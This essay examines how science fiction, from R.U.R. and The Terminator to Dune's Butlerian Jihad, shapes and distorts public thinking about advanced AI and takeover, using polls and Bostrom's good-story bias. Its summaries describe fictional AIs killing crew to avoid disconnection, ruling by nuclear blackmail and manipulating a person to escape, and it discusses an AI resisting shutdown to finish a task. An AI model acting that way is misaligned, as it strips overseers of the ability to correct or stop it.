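# How science fiction shapes and distorts thinking about advanced AI

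## The stories people know and why they matter

Science fiction has portrayed artificial minds for more than a century, and for most of that time they existed only in fiction. Most people therefore got their first picture of artificial intelligence (AI) from plays, novels and films, and many still reason from that picture now that real systems are in daily use. Some expect the future the stories showed them, while others dismiss warnings about AI because they sound like film plots.

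Both habits appear in a familiar exchange where one person raises the risks of advanced AI and the other answers with a film. In September 2026 the US Vice President, JD Vance, dismissed fears that AI could turn into a "Skynet"-like force that takes control of nuclear weapons and unleashes killer robots, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). Skynet is the military computer network that turns on humanity in *The Terminator*. But Vance also warned that the most powerful models already pose significant cybersecurity risks. About a week earlier, when technology executives talked of a threat to human existence, President Donald Trump insisted that "robots" would not be attacking humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Those executives are worried mostly about software, so a reassurance about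 robots doesn't address much of their concern.

People who are worried about AI cite the same films. *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (World Literature Today, 2023) quotes an email from an alarmed filmmaker: "No one seems to remember SkyNet or any sci-fi writer's admonition". Vance used Skynet as an example of something that will not happen, while the filmmaker used it as a warning the world had already received. The film is not evidence for either view, since a screenwriter made Skynet up.

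### Terms

Science fiction is fiction whose plot depends on imagined science or technology that the author presents as possible without magic. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. The term includes systems that nobody has built yet. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes, with or without force.

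Under that last definition, a takeover does not require most of what a film would show, such as robots, a war, or a machine that hates people or has feelings of any kind. If AI systems came to run a country's banks, power grid and army, and its citizens wanted to switch them off but could not, that would be a takeover even if nobody had died. A robot murdering its owner would not meet the definition, although it would be more dramatic to watch.

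People also use stories in different ways, and mixing these up causes a good deal of confusion. Someone who watches *The Terminator* for fun is using it as entertainment. A lecturer who says "imagine a defence computer that resists being switched off, a bit like Skynet" is using it as an illustration. The film helps the audience picture the claim, but the lecturer still has to give them reasons to believe it. Someone who says that AI will turn on us because Skynet did is using the film as evidence. One way to tell illustration from evidence is to remove the film from the argument and see whether any reasons for the claim remain. If none do, the film was being used as evidence.

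In practice, people easily confuse stories with forecasts. *8 Hollywood films where AI is front and centre* (2026), an Associated Press list that ran in the South China Morning Post, recommended eight films that "strikingly foretell the tech's consequences". The word "foretell" presents the films as successful forecasts.

### Eight works

A few works come up so often in arguments about AI that it helps to know the outline of each.

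- Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", for artificial workers of living tissue that a factory mass-produces and that rise up and wipe out nearly all of humanity.
- Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which began to appear in 1940 and include those in the book *I, Robot* (1950), mostly concern humanlike machines with built-in rules against harming people, the Three Laws of Robotics.
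- In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) the machine is HAL 9000, a spaceship's talking computer, which kills all but one of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it.
- *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is about an American missile-control computer that links up with its Soviet counterpart and rules the world by threatening to launch.
- James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) has Skynet, a defence network that starts a nuclear war against humanity and sends a humanlike killing machine back through time.
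- In *The Matrix* (1999) machines that have already defeated humanity keep people in a simulated world and draw energy from their bodies.
- *Her* (2013) has no robot at all, only an operating system with a warm voice, with which a lonely man falls in love.
- *Ex Machina* (2014) features Ava, a robot in the shape of a young woman, which charms a visiting programmer into helping it escape and then leaves him locked inside.

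Only four of the eight are plainly about an AI takeover: *R.U.R.*, *Colossus*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In *Colossus*, unlike the other three, the computer wins mainly by blackmail, with little fighting. HAL and Ava each endanger a handful of people in a closed space. The system in *Her* harms nobody physically and eventually leaves. *I, Robot* is hard to classify because in its last story the machines that manage the world economy have begun to make humanity's decisions, gently and for its own good. So "like in the films" could mean a massacre, a threat to a few people, a love affair or gentle control by machines, and people who use the phrase seldom say which.

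According to World Literature Today, the pattern of the creature that destroys its maker goes back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), and friendly machines such as those in *Interstellar* are harder to remember. Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is an unusual story about thinking machines, because its characters live thousands of years after a revolt destroyed them.

### How many people know them

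Two statistics that have circulated as proof that fiction plays a large part in what the public knows about AI look less solid in their original sources. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites both, reporting that only 19% of Americans in a 2016 poll had seen none of several AI films, and that 58% of respondents in a later survey got information about AI from films, television and social media.

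The 19% comes from CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), for which interviewers telephoned 1,021 American adults that February and asked them to choose the best film about artificial intelligence. Those 19% answered "haven't seen any". *I, Robot* (the 2004 film that borrows Asimov's title) led with 27%, *The Terminator* took 18%, and five other films shared another 28%. Nearly three quarters could therefore pick a favourite from a short list, and two films accounted for well over half of those choices. The poll doesn't establish that the other 81% had all seen an AI film, because several per cent neither picked a film nor said they hadn't seen any.

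The 58% figure has a weaker basis. It appears in *Survey Shows Wide Gap in Consumer Sentiment on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a press release from the venture capital firm Blumberg Capital about surveys of 1,000 US consumers. The firm counted films, television and social media together. Television and social media carry news and much else besides fiction, so we can learn very little about fiction from this figure.

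In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues, most of them at Google, worked with the polling company Ipsos to survey 10,005 people in eight countries about where they had learned about AI. The survey listed "movies or TV shows" separately from television reports and commentary, and respondents could name several sources. Forty per cent named films or shows, just behind television reports (42%) and social media (45%), and ahead of magazine or online articles (32%) and family and friends (31%). Only 13% said they had learned about AI from using products that contain it. The sample came from online panels, which in Brazil, India and Nigeria lean towards city dwellers, so the percentages do not describe those whole populations.

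An American survey from the following spring supports the same conclusion. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked 1,222 people where they got their information about AI. Entertainment media got 560 mentions and the news 572, each from a little under half of the sample. Asked to describe AI in one word, 37% thought of a robot or android. Another 11% thought of future technology, often naming a fictional character such as HAL 9000 or R2-D2, the small helpful robot in *Star Wars*. When given a list of images, respondents chose helpful robots most often, with 647 mentions, followed by killer robots with 527.

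A majority of the same respondents (54%) called the AI in *Her* realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* series and 29% for *The Matrix*. Audiences evidently distinguish plausible portrayals from implausible ones to some degree, and they did so two years before anyone could chat with a convincing machine. All of this evidence relies on people's own accounts of where their ideas come from, which they may not know very well. Finding out whether films change beliefs requires experiments and comparisons rather than polls of this kind.

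Any given film about AI may be unfamiliar to many people. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304029* (2023) asked 2,201 American adults for their opinion of 25 films about AI. Sixty per cent had no opinion of *M3GAN*, a horror film about a murderous doll that had reached cinemas only three months before, and 53% had none of Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* from 2001. Among people over 65, 84% had no opinion of *M3GAN*, compared with 38% of those under 35. Some people with no opinion of a film may still have seen it, but the results suggest that people don't all know the same stories about machines.

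OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and so has a stake in the answer, published a more recent survey of 1,000 American adults in its policy newsletter in June 2025. *R2 or T2?* reports that 65% said they often or sometimes see AI in films, and 66% said the same of video games. It also cites an analysis by the publication Stat Significant, which found AI in nearly 15% of this decade's films, up from about 5% in the early 2000s. When asked whether the portrayals in films and television could become reality, 54% of respondents said they already had or would in time, and 14% said they never would. The question did not specify a portrayal, so someone thinking of R2-D2 and someone thinking of the Terminator could both have said yes and meant opposite things.

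Old films about AI have remained popular as the real technology has arrived. In October, Hamilton (2026) reported in *'Terminator' Surges in Streaming Viewership as AI Panic Triggers 'Anxiety Rewatch' Trend* that audiences were returning to *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* amid the news about AI, and put *The Terminator*'s streaming revenue at nearly $170 million in a single quarter. That figure is better evidence of demand than of why people watched, and the "anxiety" is the article's interpretation.

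### Old pictures and real machines

For most of the last century, people who wanted to know what a thinking machine was like had only these stories to go on. Now they can also look at real AI systems. By late 2026 the leading models could hold a conversation on almost any subject, write working software, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Their abilities were still uneven, and they did some ordinary office work worse than a careful employee would. Personal experience of AI had also become common. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about. Seven years earlier, only 13% of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed had named personal experience as a source of what they knew about AI. The questions and populations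 differ, but the change is too large to be explained by wording alone.

So far, experience with AI has not simply replaced the old pictures. Using a chatbot for recipes may make Skynet seem more ridiculous, while reading that the same kind of system can break into computers may make it seem less so. Public worry was high in the autumn of 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In *Cineplexity*, a broadcast from the American radio network NPR, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) introduced the long history of killer AI in cinema by saying that those works now "feel more real than ever". But the poll numbers should not be credited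 to Hollywood, because by then people were also influenced by the news, the public warnings of AI executives and their own use of the technology, and no poll can separate those influences from that of films they saw when they were young.

Experience can mislead people about AI, because the assistant on someone's phone is a guide to present products but only a rough guide to systems that do not exist yet. To think about future systems, people have arguments, extrapolations and stories, and stories are by far the easiest to remember.

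### Two opposite errors

People can go wrong with a story by believing it too readily. One American told Kelley and colleagues that anyone familiar with science fiction should know how AI turns out: "It ALWAYS ends badly". That is roughly fair as a description of films, but the speaker was treating fictional endings as evidence about real AI, when writers chose every one of them.

The opposite error is to reject a claim because it appeared in a story. Suppose a researcher argues that a capable AI system might resist being switched off because it could not then finish its task. A listener who replies "that's just HAL" has noted a resemblance but has not answered the argument. Vance's remark about Skynet would be an example of this error if the likeness to the film were his only reason for thinking a machine seizure of nuclear weapons unlikely, but a person can have good reasons for thinking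 so.

The word "Skynet" combines several ideas that have little to do with one another: time travel, robots with human skin, a computer in charge of nuclear missiles, and a machine that acts to prevent its own shutdown. Readers can dismiss time travel at once. Whether a government would give a computer control of its missiles is a question about military policy, while researchers can test real models to see whether they resist shutdown. It is a mistake to accept or reject "Skynet" as a whole, because these ideas need to be judged separately.

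## The ban on thinking machines in Dune

Frank Herbert set *Dune* (1965) in a far future with spaceships and force fields but no computers, and he explained why in only a few lines of a very long novel. Long before the story begins, people revolted against thinking machines, Herbert's term for computers and robots that do the work of a human mind. His characters call this revolt the Butlerian Jihad, and their religion still forbids building such machines. Opponents of AI often quote those lines. Many readers' idea of the Jihad as a war against killer robots comes mainly from books that other writers published after Herbert died in 1986.

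### What the 1965 novel says

The main passage on the ban is in the opening chapter. Gaius Helen Mohiam belongs to the Bene Gesserit, a secretive and politically influential sisterhood. She has just tested fifteen-year-old Paul Atreides by holding a poisoned needle to his neck while his hand seems to burn in a box. She tells him that an animal would pull away, while a human can endure. When Paul asks why she tests for humans, she answers that it is to set him free. She explains that men once "turned their thinking over to machines" hoping for freedom, but that this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them".

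In Mohiam's account, people willingly gave up their own thinking, and they were then enslaved by other people who had machines, not by the machines themselves. Leanpub (2026), announcing Ian Johnson's book *Other Men With Machines*, complains that almost nobody finishes Herbert's sentence about machines. That is a fair complaint about how people quote the passage, although it is two sentences in the novel. Mohiam is also hardly a neutral historian, since her order owes its position partly to the ban.

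Paul replies with a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a man's mind." Mohiam recognises it from the Orange Catholic Bible, the scripture that Herbert's future humanity shares, but thinks it should have forbidden machines that "counterfeit a human mind". The difference matters more now than in 1965. A likeness only has to resemble the original, but a counterfeit is meant to pass for it. A chatbot that poses as a human friend breaks both versions, while a program that plans delivery routes arguably breaks only Paul's, since planning is mental work but the program doesn't pretend to be anyone.

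Most of the remaining detail is at the back of the book, in appendices and a glossary that Herbert wrote as if scholars of his imagined empire had compiled them. In the glossary he defines the Jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" that ran from 201 to 108 B.G. ("before Guild", counted back from the start of the Spacing Guild's monopoly on space travel). The same entry repeats the commandment, with "human mind" in place of "man's mind". In an appendix on religion, Herbert adds that the revolt brought "two generations of chaos", in which the masses overthrew "the god of machine-logic" and adopted a new principle, "Man may not be replaced." Herbert includes conscious robots among the targets but doesn't describe any that rebelled.

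Human specialists took over the machines' work. Mohiam says the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop, and that people founded schools to train them. The Spacing Guild concentrates on something close to pure mathematics, and the Bene Gesserit on politics. Noble families employ Mentats, people trained in logic whom the glossary calls "human computers". *Mentats Explained* (Pak, 2026) calls the Mentats part of the reason computers are missing from *Dune*. That reverses the order of events, because the ban came first, but the Mentats do help explain how the nobles manage without computers.

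The ban is also narrower than people often assume. Herbert's glossary includes the servok, a clockwork device for simple tasks that remained legal, although Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* describes a wholesale ban on new robots. The glossary also mentions two planets, Ix and Richese, that escaped the worst of the revolt and still lead the empire in machinery. The hunter-seeker, a small flying weapon popular with assassins, is legal too, perhaps because a human must steer it from a nearby console.

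### What the revolt was against

Characters in Herbert's five sequels occasionally mention the Jihad but never tell its story. *Dune notes*, a fan's annotated collection of passages, gathers many of these remarks. According to one, people had once "been guided by an artificial intelligence, computer brains". The emperor Leto II, who carries the memories of his ancestors, gives the fullest explanation in *God Emperor of Dune* (1981): "The target of the Jihad was a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He says people had let machines take over their sense of beauty and the part of themselves that makes "living judgments".

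Leto makes a similar point when a young woman named Siona accuses him of defying the Jihad by using a machine from Ix. He answers that the real danger of such machines is that they "increase the number of things we can do without thinking", in an exchange a reader copied into the forum thread *Things we do without thinking*. Great Books Guy (2025) quotes another line from the same novel, in which the Ixians have made devices "in the image of the mind", which is what had set off the slaughter.

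*Dune notes* uses these passages to argue that the Jihad was not a response to murderous robots. Leto remembers a preacher of the revolt declaring that "Humans must set their own guidelines", and the notes point out that nobody in a zombie film rallies the survivors by complaining that zombies cannot set guidelines. The notes also cite Paul's sister Alia, who shares these ancestral memories and longs for a "compliant machine" to advise her, which would be a strange wish if she remembered machines enslaving humanity.

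This reading of what Herbert published is persuasive, but part of it is an argument from silence, since he never described what the revolt was like for those who lived through it. He did imagine machines wiping people out in *God Emperor of Dune*, where Siona has a vision of "seeking machines" closing in on the last humans as they hide in burrows. However, he set that scene in a possible future, not in the history of the Jihad.

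Herbert was less worried about computers when he wrote about them outside fiction. He wrote a guide to home computers with Max Barnard, a computer professional who had designed Herbert's home system. *Without Me You're Nothing* (2018), a blog post with the same title as the guide, describes the guide's aim as demystifying the personal computer. According to the extracts in *Dune notes*, Herbert called the idea that computer intelligence would defeat human intelligence a scare story: "That makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen." He thought the fault lay in how people used their tools, and he questioned the power structures that had grown up around them, which suggests that he meant Mohiam's remark about "other men" seriously. But he was writing about the home computers of around 1980, so his confidence is no more evidence about today's AI than his novel is.

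### The debt to Samuel Butler

The word "Butlerian" probably refers to the English writer Samuel Butler. In June 1863, while living in New Zealand, Butler published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much as living things do, that people were becoming slaves who tended them, and that the machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". He ended by calling for "war to the death" against machines of every sort. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* says only that people think the letter inspired Herbert's Jihad. The name and the similar ideas make the connection likely but don't prove it.

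Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, later cited. The narrator reaches a country whose people keep their ancestors' machines in museums. According to Sci Phi Journal, his pocket watch provokes fear and anger there, and he may be tried for bringing machinery back. He learns the reason from "The Book of the Machines", whose author had persuaded the Erewhonians that machines would eventually supplant them. They had then destroyed every machine introduced in the previous 271 years, a figure they reached through a series of compromises. Butler was being funny, but he had noticed that anyone who bans machines has to decide which ones, a real difficulty that Herbert passed over.

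Butler and Herbert feared different things. Butler's machines are a rival species, and it hardly matters who owns them, whereas Mohiam's concern is entirely with who owns them. The Jihad may also have come from the fear of computers in Herbert's own society, as O'Reilly's study *Frank Herbert* suggests, though the article it cites in support dates from 1968, three years after the novel.

### How the revolt became a war

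*The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), edited by the literary scholar Willis McNelly, gave the revolt a heroine and a cause: Jehanne Butler discovers that the computer in charge of a hospital has had her healthy unborn child aborted. In the extracts reproduced in Driftless Area Review's *Commonplace Book* (2026), once Jehanne is gone, the Jihad is left with "no higher objective than the destruction of the computers". It then dwindles as it runs out of computers to destroy, leaving poverty, opportunity and a lasting hatred of thinking machines. In another entry, the Bene Gesserit sponsor the campaign because it would remove a rival in predicting the future and so protect their own power.

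McNelly later said that he and Herbert had planned to write a novel about the Jihad together, roughly following the encyclopedia's account, and that Herbert had approved the outline before he died. McNelly had no notes from Herbert to support this. Herbert's son Brian and the novelist Kevin J. Anderson told a very different version in a trilogy that began with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002). In an extract from the opening carried by Powell's, a computer network takes over one planet after another, names itself Omnius and holds its worlds in an "iron grip" for a thousand years. *Butlerian Jihad*, a plot summary, attributes the start of the uprising to Serena Butler's grief after a robot kills her small son. The trilogy ends with human forces defeating the machine armies.

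The prequels keep part of Mohiam's account. Before Omnius, a group of human tyrants called the Titans used machines to conquer an empire, and Omnius then seized power from them. The story therefore includes "other men with machines", but only as background to a war with the machines themselves. Brian Herbert has said that he found his father's notes for a seventh *Dune* novel in a safe-deposit box, and Anderson has said that the two of them used other boxes of notes for an earlier set of prequels. Neither statement shows that Frank Herbert planned the Jihad as a war of liberation from machine rulers, and many fans doubt that the notes included Omnius.

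| Version | Who oppresses whom | Why the revolt starts | What the ban covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* (1872) | Nobody yet | A book persuades people that machines will supplant them | Machines that came into use in the past 271 years |
| *Dune* (1965) | People with machines enslave people who have handed over their thinking | Herbert names no single event | Machines "in the likeness of a human mind", but not simple automatic devices |
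| Herbert's sequels (1969 to 1985) | Machines guide people, who lose their own judgement | Hatred of machines that imitate the mind, and of the attitude behind them | Machines that imitate human thought, though Ix keeps making them |
| *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984) | Computers in charge of institutions make decisions about people's lives | A hospital computer has Jehanne Butler's healthy unborn child aborted | Computers |
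| Prequels by Brian Herbert and Anderson (from 2002) | Omnius and its robots enslave humanity | A robot kills Serena Butler's son | Thinking machines, once humans have beaten them in war |

Two people can therefore say "Butlerian Jihad" and mean nearly opposite things. A reader of the 1965 novel might worry mainly about a handful of companies owning the machines everyone depends on, while a reader of the prequels would worry about AI takeover and care little which company had built the system.

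### What the ban takes for granted

In every version of the story, the ban more or less works for a very long time. That makes it attractive as a model for real policy, but Herbert could decide that his ban had worked, and he gave it several advantages that no government has.

One is religious authority over all of humanity. Paul knows the commandment by heart, and everybody else seems to as well. Herbert's appendix on religion describes the violence involved in reaching this unity. The followers of the various faiths have killed billions before their leaders agree to meet, and riots kill another eighty million people while a commission compiles the shared Bible. Mobs lynch eighteen of the commission's delegates within two months of their returning home with it. Nobody who recommends the ban as a model would accept a fraction of that violence.

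In *Dune*, a treaty called the Great Convention forbids the use of nuclear weapons against people. The Guild, the noble houses and the emperor uphold it, each strong enough to restrain the others. The novel describes no comparable enforcement for the ban on thinking machines, which rests only on scripture and a shared horror of such machines. Real governments that wanted to stop the development of advanced AI would need something much closer to the Convention, with inspectors, penalties and some reason for each country to believe that the others were complying.

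In *Dune*, Herbert never treats detecting thinking machines as a problem. That was a natural assumption in 1965, when a computer filled a room. Today a trained AI model is a set of files that people can copy, and many models are already stored on private computers around the world. The chips used to train chatbots can also be used to forecast the weather. But training the largest models takes enormous data centres that would be hard to hide, so a ban on those models alone would be easier to enforce than a ban on anything resembling a mind. The commandment in *Dune* doesn't help in deciding where to set that size limit.

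The fictional ban also lasts for more than ten thousand years, in large part because all of humanity lives in a single empire, so no rival civilisation gains an advantage by keeping its computers. Herbert was more realistic than many of the people who cite him in showing that even this ban is not fully effective. Ix and Richese keep their industries, and by the time of *God Emperor of Dune* the Ixians are again building devices modelled on the mind, with the emperor among their customers.

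Mentats can replace computers because Herbert wrote them that way. No school could train real people to do the calculations behind a modern power grid or bank. The empire also replaced its dependence on machines with dependence on something scarcer, a drug called spice. The Guild's navigators need spice, which comes from only one planet, and much of the plot is a struggle over who controls it.

The ban may not have achieved its purpose, either. Mohiam's complaint is that machines allowed some men to enslave others. Her own society has no such machines, but it has hereditary rulers, a rigid class system and many slaves. The glossary lists a plant whose vines serve as whips in "slave cribs" on the planet of Paul's enemies. If *Dune* were evidence about anything, it would suggest that people can practise slavery without computers.

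Anyone drafting a real ban would have to decide whether it covered all AI or only the most capable systems, who would update the definition as the technology changed, what would happen to patients and businesses that already relied on the banned systems, and what evidence would justify lifting the ban. Herbert did not need to answer these questions because he set the revolt in the distant past. Popular Science suggests that the Jihad was mainly a clever way to avoid the subject of future AI so that he could write about power, gender and the structure of society. It works very well for that purpose, but it offers almost no guidance on how to ban AI in reality.

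### The Butlerian Jihad as a slogan

Critics of AI were borrowing the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" before 2025. In *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, Settecase (2024) answered "kind of", suggesting that it might be time to shun generative AI, which produces text and images. By 2026 others were applying the phrase to organised opposition. In a September podcast, *whither the Butlerian Jihad?*, Weinberg (2026) welcomed the growing protests against AI but criticised some other responses as desperate and "counter-productive adventurism". A personal boycott and a protest movement have little in common with the century of religious violence in *Dune*. People who use the phrase are usually half joking, though the joke depends on the reference to a holy war.

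The phrase "Butlerian Jihad" has been applied loosely to Pope Leo XIV, who has called for AI to be governed, whereas the commandment in *Dune* forbids it. In May 2026 the Pope published his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Within days, *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* (McBryde, 2026) said that he had declared the Butlerian Jihad, and in October the site ProgrammerHumor.io posted a meme titled *Pope Declares Butlerian Jihad* (2026). The comparison has some appeal because a religious leader was warning about machines in the name of human dignity. Later in October, the Pope told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that the world needs institutions to put ethical principles into practice, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations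 in guiding AI's development* (2026).

Some who reject the slogan respond with another work of science fiction. James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy and favours faster technological progress, titled an October 2026 essay *Less "Dune," more "Foundation"*. *Foundation* is Isaac Asimov's series about scholars who use a mathematical science of society to shorten the dark age after a galactic empire falls. It is more hopeful than *Dune* about what knowledge can do, but it is no better as evidence about AI.

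The last film in Denis Villeneuve's *Dune* trilogy has brought the ban to a wider audience. The release of its teaser prompted Villar's (2026) newspaper column, *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI*, on how Herbert's approach to AI differs from that of other science fiction. Pak's explainer on the missing computers followed in early December. Villeneuve's first two films leave the Jihad almost unexplained, so many viewers will learn about it from articles like these, or from the quotation circulating on social media, rather than from the novel.

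The phrase has also come up in a criminal case. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail over a fence at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman in April 2026. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), they also allege that he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He faces federal and local charges and has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. On 8 July 2026 a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment.

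McBryde noticed, near the end of a *Guardian* article, that Moreno-Gama's username on the chat platform Discord was "Butlerian Jihadist". McBryde took this as confirming a prediction that the phrase would become political vocabulary and lead to violence, and the essay calls the attack the first blow in the Jihad. The username shows that Moreno-Gama had borrowed Herbert's vocabulary, but not that he had read the novel, let alone that the novel caused the attack. The court has heard about his mental illness, and prosecutors say he had written about his opposition to AI companies. According to McBryde, Moreno-Gama had also taken part in the online forums of anti-AI groups, which advocate nonviolence and distanced themselves from the attack. Any of these would be a more obvious place to look for a motive than the username, since Settecase, Weinberg and many others have used the name without attacking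 anyone.

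## Why stories favour spectacle

Frank Herbert gave the Butlerian Jihad only a few lines, mostly about people who let machines do their thinking. His successors wrote three novels about it and turned it into a war against a robot empire. The change makes sense as storytelling, because a society that slowly loses the habit of thinking gives a novelist little to describe from chapter to chapter.

A future may be missing from films because it is unlikely or because it would make a dull film. Viewers can't tell which from the films alone.

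### What a plot needs

Most plots need a conflict, so stories tend to favour futures in which machines rise up and people fight back, as in *R.U.R.*, over those in which people hand over control one convenient step at a time, without a fight. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 Royal Society report from a joint project with the University of Cambridge, describes engaging utopias as notoriously hard to write too, since in a perfect world "nothing really happens because nothing goes wrong".

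Because stories need trouble, they also tend to show safety measures failing. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Kanta Dihal calls Asimov's laws of robotics "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them. Laws that always worked would have left Asimov with very few stories, so his robots keep meeting cases that the laws handle badly. Someone who knows AI safety measures only from fiction has seen most of them fail, but those failures serve the plot and are not evidence of how well real measures work.

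Characters need motives that an audience can follow, so stories favour machines that hate people, fear death or want to be free over machines that do enormous harm without any feeling about their victims. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) imagined people asking a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. It has a goal but no grudge, which would give an actor little to play. Harm is even harder to dramatise when it has no single culprit, as when thousands of ordinary AI systems from different companies each do their jobs and the combined result is bad.

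On screen, the audience also has to see what is happening. The Royal Society report points out that film and television require bodies, and that a human shape is the simplest way to fit a machine into a human drama. Screen stories therefore tend to feature robots rather than software running in a distant data centre. The last two *Mission: Impossible* films tried a villain without a body, an AI called the Entity. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* criticises the character for having little beyond a master plan.

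Filmmakers have limited time, so they tend to favour a single moment when the machine wakes up or turns on its makers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told National Geographic that he expects machine intelligence to keep developing unevenly, without crossing a single threshold. A system could realistically be brilliant at mathematics and poor at office work for several years, but that doesn't give a film a turning point.

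Finally, the human side needs a chance of winning. If the machine won before anyone noticed a contest had begun, the heroes would have nothing to do, so screenwriters give it an off switch, a central computer or some other weakness that a small group can reach.

Studios copy what has worked. The Royal Society report quotes Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, complaining that studios approve films based on past ones. *The Terminator* had five sequels by 2019.

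Other stories are still possible, especially in prose, which can describe things that a camera can't show. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) is about people who have come to depend completely on a machine with no body, and Iain M. Banks wrote a series of novels about a society run by benevolent AIs. But even Forster ends his story with a catastrophe, when the machine breaks down.

### Good-story bias

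Nick Bostrom described a "good-story bias" in a 2002 paper that classifies the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential. He argued that if television, films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should suspect ourselves of overestimating the likelihood of futures that make good stories, because they will seem more familiar and more real.

Bostrom gives the example of humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to take its place. He thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an invasion of monsters or robot warriors, but few films show it because "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". People may then dismiss sudden extinction as far-fetched when it is just unfamiliar.

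Bostrom concludes that people who accept the bias may want to raise their estimates for boring possibilities and lower them for dramatic ones. He suggests that this correction might increase the total risk, since it takes probability away from robot wars but adds it to all the duller ways things could go wrong. Someone who stops worrying about AI after realising that *The Terminator* is unrealistic has lowered their estimate for the dramatic outcomes without raising it for the dull ones.

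Bostrom proposed the bias without measuring it. He introduced it with the word "suppose" and described the psychology of risk as a messy field with ambiguous data. His argument gives people a reason to distrust the feeling that a scenario is realistic when that feeling may come from films. It does not support any particular boring scenario, because plenty of dull ideas about the future are wrong.

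### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that AI is going to escape human control, with a 60% chance of a gradual loss of control, a 30% chance of a sudden loss without a struggle, and a 10% chance of a robot war. Suppose too that writers come up with 1,000 film ideas in those proportions, and that studios film 1% of the ideas about each of the first two futures but 20% of the ideas about a robot war.

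| Future | Likelihood | Ideas | Chance of being filmed | Films | Share of films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of control | 60% | 600 | 1% | 6 | 21% |
| Sudden loss without a struggle | 30% | 300 | 1% | 3 | 10% |
| Robot war | 10% | 100 | 20% | 20 | 69% |

Robot war is the least likely future, but it fills about 69% of the films. A viewer who took the films as a fair sample would think a robot war nearly seven times as likely as it is, and a gradual loss of control about a third as likely as it is. Memory could make this worse. If people remembered each war film twice as well as the others, robot wars would make up about 82% of what they remembered.

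Dividing the number of films of each kind by the chance that a studio would film such an idea undoes the weighting. Six divided by 0.01 is 600, three divided by 0.01 is 300, and 20 divided by 0.2 is 100, which restores the original proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%. The robot war is still possible, but its share falls from 20 of the 29 films to 10% of the ideas.

In real life nobody knows a story's chances of being filmed, and the answer depends heavily on them. The same 29 films could come from a world in which a robot war was 50% likely and studios were only a little over twice as keen to film it as the alternatives. The example also assumes that writers' ideas match the real likelihoods, but writers take many of their ideas from older stories and the worries of their time. The number of films about robot wars is therefore almost no evidence of how likely one is, and any estimate has to start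 from other evidence.

### What studies of AI fiction have found

Real stories about AI are more varied than the three futures in that example. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some fictional and some not, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope that AI will give them much longer lives, and fear losing their identity in the process.
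- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant.
- They hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that humans will no longer need one another.
- They hope that AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will turn against them.

Only the last of these fears matches the plot of *The Terminator*. *Her* fits the third pair much better. The categories describe kinds of story, not how common each kind is, so they don't show that one AI story in eight is about an uprising.

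Cave and Dihal treat control as the link between each hope and its corresponding fear. The Royal Society report reached a similar view through four workshops with more than 150 experts, held between May 2017 and May 2018. One analysis presented there, based on more than 100,000 film subtitles, found that control, or the loss of it, recurred in films about AI. This theme brings the films closer to researchers' concerns than their robots make them seem, since an AI takeover is by definition a loss of control. The report covers the English-speaking West and does not claim to be a systematic review, so its generalisations rest largely on the participants' judgement.

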